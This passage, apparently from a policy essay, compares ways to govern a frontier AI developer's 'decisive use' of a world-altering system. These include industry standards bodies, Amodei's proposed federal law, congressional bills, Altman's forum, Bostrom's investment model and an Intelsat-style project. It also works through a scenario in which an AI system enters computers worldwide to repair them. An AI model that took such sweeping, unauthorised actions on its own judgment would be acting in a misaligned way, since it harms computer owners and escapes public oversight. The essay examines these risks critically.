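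But winning an election does not entitle officials to use a company however they like. They can lawfully direct it when the legislature has granted a power for the purpose they are pursuing, and when they give reasons and treat similar companies alike. Courts and legislators must also be able to intervene in time to make a difference. Direction becomes capture when officials use the company to serve themselves or their party, or to punish critics. Companies can also capture officials, so that the companies' interests determine what the officials order.

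By these standards, the Pentagon was entitled to stop buying a product whose terms it disliked, but not to punish Anthropic for criticising it. Lin found that it had punished the company, although the D.C. majority concluded that the exclusion it reviewed was about the contract. The June order falls between direction and capture. It was temporary and had a plausible purpose, but officials gave no public reasons, singled out one company and stretched a law Congress had written for exports. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

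Even a lawful order can be troubling when the law is out of date. For example, Amodei notes that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant, and that AI could assemble these into a picture of anyone's life. Rozenshtein, who later filed a brief on Anthropic's side, argues that Congress, not the Pentagon or a company, should settle such questions.

The president's word alone should not be enough to authorize a decisive use. In 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. He considered the situation an emergency, and many people supported his purpose, but the Supreme Court ruled eight weeks later that he had needed authority from Congress. He returned the mills that day. If a president ordered a developer to attack another country's networks without asking Congress, the developer would have good legal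 grounds to refuse, but it might have only minutes to do so.

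## Can the firms' expertise be used without giving them the final say?

The engineers who build a dangerous system could report what they know to someone else, who would decide what to do. The heads of three leading developers have each proposed such an arrangement, and researchers have proposed others. Nearly all of these plans deal with product releases, so it takes some work to determine who, under each plan, would decide whether a developer may disable another country's networks.

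### Inspectors paid by the industry

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) called for an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. Developers would provide most of its funding, because good engineers and large-scale tests are expensive. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Any model that scored highly enough on the body's benchmarks would count as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin. At first, developers would submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States.

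Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). One clear advantage of his plan over a statute is that the body could revise its tests every quarter. It would also eventually write its own secret tests, so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

But the review starts only when a developer wants to release a system. A developer that kept a system to itself and used it to attack somebody would not have to submit it. Hassabis adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the developers "if deemed necessary", but he does not explain who would decide that. So the developer would still control any decisive use of its system, and only a government using some other law could overrule it. A developer that refused to cooperate would at worst lose the right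 to sell that model in the United States.

The body would also need a legal basis. According to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026), the SEC, which oversees FINRA, is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. An agency that knew more about AI would probably need an act of Congress before it could do the same. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court stopped even FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because letting a private body act alone was probably unconstitutional. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning a standards authority that would have no government oversight at first. It could therefore advise its members but would struggle to bind anyone else.

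In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other advocacy groups in asking the Senate to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards. They argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what the companies choose to disclose.

Dean Ball proposes that the government license several private bodies, instead of one, to certify developers. Certified developers would gain some legal protection. Competition should make the certifiers quick and technically capable, but could also make them lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later collapsed. A government can reduce this danger by withdrawing a lenient certifier's licence, which would also threaten its clients' legal protection.

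Voluntary certification could work well for routine safety practices, but it offers very little control over a decisive use of a world-altering system. The protection that comes with a certificate concerns what customers do with a model, so a developer that launched an attack itself would gain nothing from it. A developer that had never volunteered for certification could ignore the certifiers.

### A regulator with the power to block

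On November 30 Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter account of the plan:

- a risk assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents;
- compulsory tests by the government or by third parties that it licenses, with the power to block both releases and training runs;
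- outside evaluators inside each company;
- a waiting period before a significantly more capable model can help improve the next one;
- capability thresholds that a model may not cross without matching gains in safety and security.

Unlike Hassabis's plan, this one would cover a system that its developer never released. A public agency could stop the developer from training it, and Amodei wants a defined administrative process so that officials cannot make arbitrary or secret decisions. A developer that refused to comply would be breaking the law. But the agency could only prohibit actions. The five elements do not establish who may order a decisive use, and they do not prevent the government from ordering one itself.

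The evaluators would help the agency act faster. METR, the research group that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, has worked inside Anthropic since October. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in November METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. A regulator would want to know that early. But METR cannot stop a training run, and it is there at Anthropic's invitation. If a statute placed evaluators inside the company, the company could not remove them, and they could report to an agency able to act the same day.

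Such evaluators would cost little compared with what they oversee. The Institute for Progress estimates that each technical employee costs $350,000 a year, so ten evaluators at each of five developers would cost $17.5 million a year. That is still more than the 2026 budget of CAISI, the government's testing centre.

Anthropic has adopted a version of the waiting period on its own. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable, though safety and security teams may use it. Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days. Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, took the gap as a sign of the commercial pressure on Anthropic, and no other explanation seems to fit as well. Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

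David Sacks bases his charge of regulatory capture on the cost of compliance. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his complaint that testing and auditing are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are now making. The objection about small models is weak, because the law would exempt companies far from the frontier. The objection about fixed costs is stronger for a well-funded newcomer, which would have to meet all five requirements as it caught up, perhaps before it had much revenue.

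A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in the autumn, and that *Politico* published in October, is better evidence for Sacks's suspicion. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a bill already before Congress. He thought it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Amodei's November plan asks for far more, but a company whose proposals differ that much from one month to the next should probably not write the final text of the law.

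### The bills before Congress

Three proposals in Congress would create some of these powers. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues describe how the proposals differ.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and would leave the testing to independent verification organisations. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also rely on such organisations but would set no binding federal safety standards. Representative Jay Obernolte, who is not formally a sponsor of the revised bill, introduced an earlier version in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the earlier bill was meant to avoid a patchwork of state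 rules.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, is the closest to Amodei's plan. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal use and before release. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of the Act's other measures would take 18 months to start. A developer three months behind the leader could catch up in a sixth of that time. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on January 3 will also lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Parekh notes that Democrats will then control both houses, though a bill would still need the president's signature.

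As Hashim and colleagues describe them, the bills specify who may stop a model but create no procedure for deciding whether someone may use one to alter the world.

### Forums, shareholders and treaties

The other plans try to give people outside the United States a say. Sam Altman wants a US-led international forum, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the forum would enforce its rules by controlling access to frontier models and markets.

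That threat would work well against a country or company that wanted to buy the best AI, but badly against the developer that already had it, which is the one that matters for a decisive use. The nuclear agency's experience also suggests that such a forum would be slow. Iranian exiles revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, but the UN Security Council did not impose sanctions over the programme until December 2006.

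Certification also requires agreed measurements and trained assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the framework OpenAI published in June specified the overriding of state laws in far more detail than either requirement. In November, Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which would rise only after developers proved their safeguards. But Parekh points out that the essay doesn't specify a role for government or a means of enforcement.

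Under Nick Bostrom's open global investment model, an AI company would sell voting shares worldwide. The model relies on familiar institutions, which he sees as an advantage if AGI arrives soon. The company's board would decide on a decisive use of the AI as quickly as it decides anything else. Shareholders could replace the directors afterwards, and the host government could overrule the board at any time.

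When Anthropic floated in November, foreign investors could invest and share in the profits, but the co-founders kept control of the general vote. Bostrom's model would need shares with real voting power, and those would go mainly to the rich. At OpenAI's reported valuation of $1.4 trillion, a 1 per cent stake would cost $14 billion, roughly what Rwanda's economy produces in a year.

Intelsat, which built the first worldwide network of communications satellites, began in 1964 as a joint venture that gave foreign governments a say in decisions as well as a chance to buy shares. Most members were represented by their governments or state telephone authorities, but the American member was Comsat, a private company that Congress had created and whose shareholders included telephone companies. Comsat started with 61 per cent of the votes. Major decisions required at least 12.5 percentage points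 more than the largest member's share, or 73.5 per cent at the start, so Comsat could block them but needed other members' votes to pass them. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped any member's vote at 40 per cent.

Forethought's proposal for an international AGI project draws on Intelsat and would give the United States a similar veto. Developers could take part as Comsat did, by owning shares and supplying the engineers, while governments kept control of the system. The member states would decide on any decisive use, and at least six would have to agree, however long that took. Developers that refused to join could not continue alone, because the members would ban frontier training outside the project.

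Intelsat took about five years to cover the world, but its members were building something none of them had yet. With AI, the United States would have to share a lead that its companies already hold. It gave up some control over satellites partly because it needed other countries to use the network, and it is much less clear what would persuade it to do the same with AI.

### One discovery, two arrangements

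A simpler way to use the developers' expertise would be a stop-only consortium, which could pause training, isolate a system or delay its use, but could never order a decisive use. A public body would have to approve any decisive use.

Suppose a developer finds that its unreleased system can defeat most of the world's cyber defences, and a foreign rival outside the consortium may have a similar system within three months. The developer could lock the system away, or report the flaws it has found to software makers. It could also let the system break into vulnerable computers everywhere and repair them, or use it to destroy the rival's data centres. The last two are decisive uses, although the repairs would look like a public service.

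In the first case, a consortium of five companies acts alone and needs four votes. By 7 p.m. the developer has isolated the system and called the others. Their engineers travel to the site to avoid sending the weights over a network, and by noon on Saturday they have confirmed the finding. The chief executives meet that afternoon, and only two of the five vote to attack the rival. At 6 p.m., 24 hours after the discovery, they approve the repairs by four votes to one, and the system starts work two hours later. The member that voted against must accept the result, and nobody outside the five companies has heard about it.

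If 500 million computers need repairs and one repair in a thousand crashes the machine, half a million computers will fail, some of them in hospitals. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but airlines cancelled thousands of flights and technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. CrowdStrike's customers had agreed to receive updates, whereas the consortium would be entering computers without permission, which is a crime in most countries. A foreign army that found an American program in its networks could not easily tell a repair from an attack.

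The host government could intervene once it knew about the repairs. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order about Anthropic's models reached the company three days after it had released them. At that speed, a stop order would arrive on Tuesday evening, after three days of repairs.

Suppose the consortium can only stop or delay a system. Any member can halt a system for 48 hours, and three of the five can extend the halt to a week. After that, the halt lapses unless the public body renews it. The public body is a board that the legislature created, with its own technical staff and an evaluator inside each company. An attack on another country would need the legislature's approval as well. The board's silence counts as a refusal, which is the opposite of the default for releases in OpenAI's June framework.

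Letting one member decide alone would be far too loose a rule for authorizing an attack, but a mistaken halt would usually cause a delay of only two days. The time limit also makes it harder for companies to keep a rival's product off the market by pretending to be worried about it.

On Friday evening the developer isolates the system as before, and the evaluator on site alerts the board within the hour. By midnight the other members have halted work on similar models. The board's staff repeat the tests overnight and confirm the finding by noon on Saturday.

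At 6 p.m. on Saturday, when the other consortium was voting to enter everybody's computers, the board approves private warnings to the makers of the most widely used software. Such warnings are ordinary practice in computer security, though each one increases the risk of a leak. On Sunday evening, three members extend the halt.

On Monday the board considers the forced repairs, for which there is a small precedent. In April 2021 a federal court in Texas allowed the FBI to remove malicious code from hundreds of hacked email servers without asking their owners first. American courts could authorise repairs in the United States, but other governments would have to permit them in their own countries. The board starts with 10,000 machines whose owners have volunteered. About one in a thousand crashes, or ten in all, and the engineers find the fault before it can reach half a million. The following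 Friday the board renews the halt on all other uses and approves repairs in the countries that have agreed. It has no power to approve the attack on the rival's data centres, and nobody asks the legislature to approve it.

The second arrangement takes a week instead of a day, which uses up about 7 per cent more of the three months. Discovering the fault is worth that short delay, but it leaves little time for repairs. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, normally gives a maker 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. If the board allowed that long, the repairs would be ready just as the rival's system was, so the board would have to set shorter deadlines for the most important software.

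If the rival were three days away, a week would be too long, and the board would need a duty officer who could approve repairs within hours, but never an attack. It would also need weekend staff, since waiting until nine on Monday morning would lose the first 63 hours.

The developers might also refuse to cooperate. Under the first arrangement, two members could block the repairs by voting no, unless a government stepped in. Under the second, the members could delay the repairs for a week at most, but the developer's engineers might still decline to run the system. They might be right to refuse, for example if they thought the repairs were unsafe. The board could hear their reasons and hire other engineers, but it would need a law giving it access to the system, and it would work more slowly without the people who built it.

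A more serious weakness of the stop-only arrangement is that if one government controls the board, it can hide something worse in the repairs it approves, and the consortium can delay this for only a week. Foreign key-holders could refuse approval, as they could in Forethought's project, but they would make every approval slower.

### Four tests

The table compares how the arrangements would handle a decisive use. The entries for the proposals assume that legislators adopt them roughly as described.

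| Arrangement | Public mandate | Commercial independence | Legality | Resistance to one government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium acting alone | None | Low, since members vote on their own and their rivals' systems | Agreed pauses risk antitrust suits, and forced repairs are a crime | Low while every member is American |
| Hassabis's standards body | Indirect, through a federal agency | Partial, since developers pay but outsiders join the board | Voluntary tests are possible now, but binding powers probably need a statute | Low |
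| Amodei's legislation | Strong at home, none abroad | Fairly high if developers do not choose the evaluators | Needs an act of Congress | Low |
| Altman's forum | Indirect, through member governments | Unclear | Needs agreements between states | Low if the United States controls access |
| Ball's licensed certifiers | Indirect, through the legislature | Partial, since developers choose their certifier | Needs a statute to limit liability | Low |
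| Bostrom's open investment | Weak, since votes follow wealth | Low, since shareholders want returns | Largely possible now, unless rivals merge | Low to moderate, since foreign owners can object but not countermand an order |
| Intelsat-style project | Fairly strong in member states, none elsewhere | Fairly high if governments hold the votes | Needs a treaty and national laws | Highest of these, if several states hold keys |
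| Stop-only consortium with a public board | Strong at home, none abroad | High for decisive uses, lower for halts | Needs a statute, including antitrust protection | Low, unless some key-holders are abroad |
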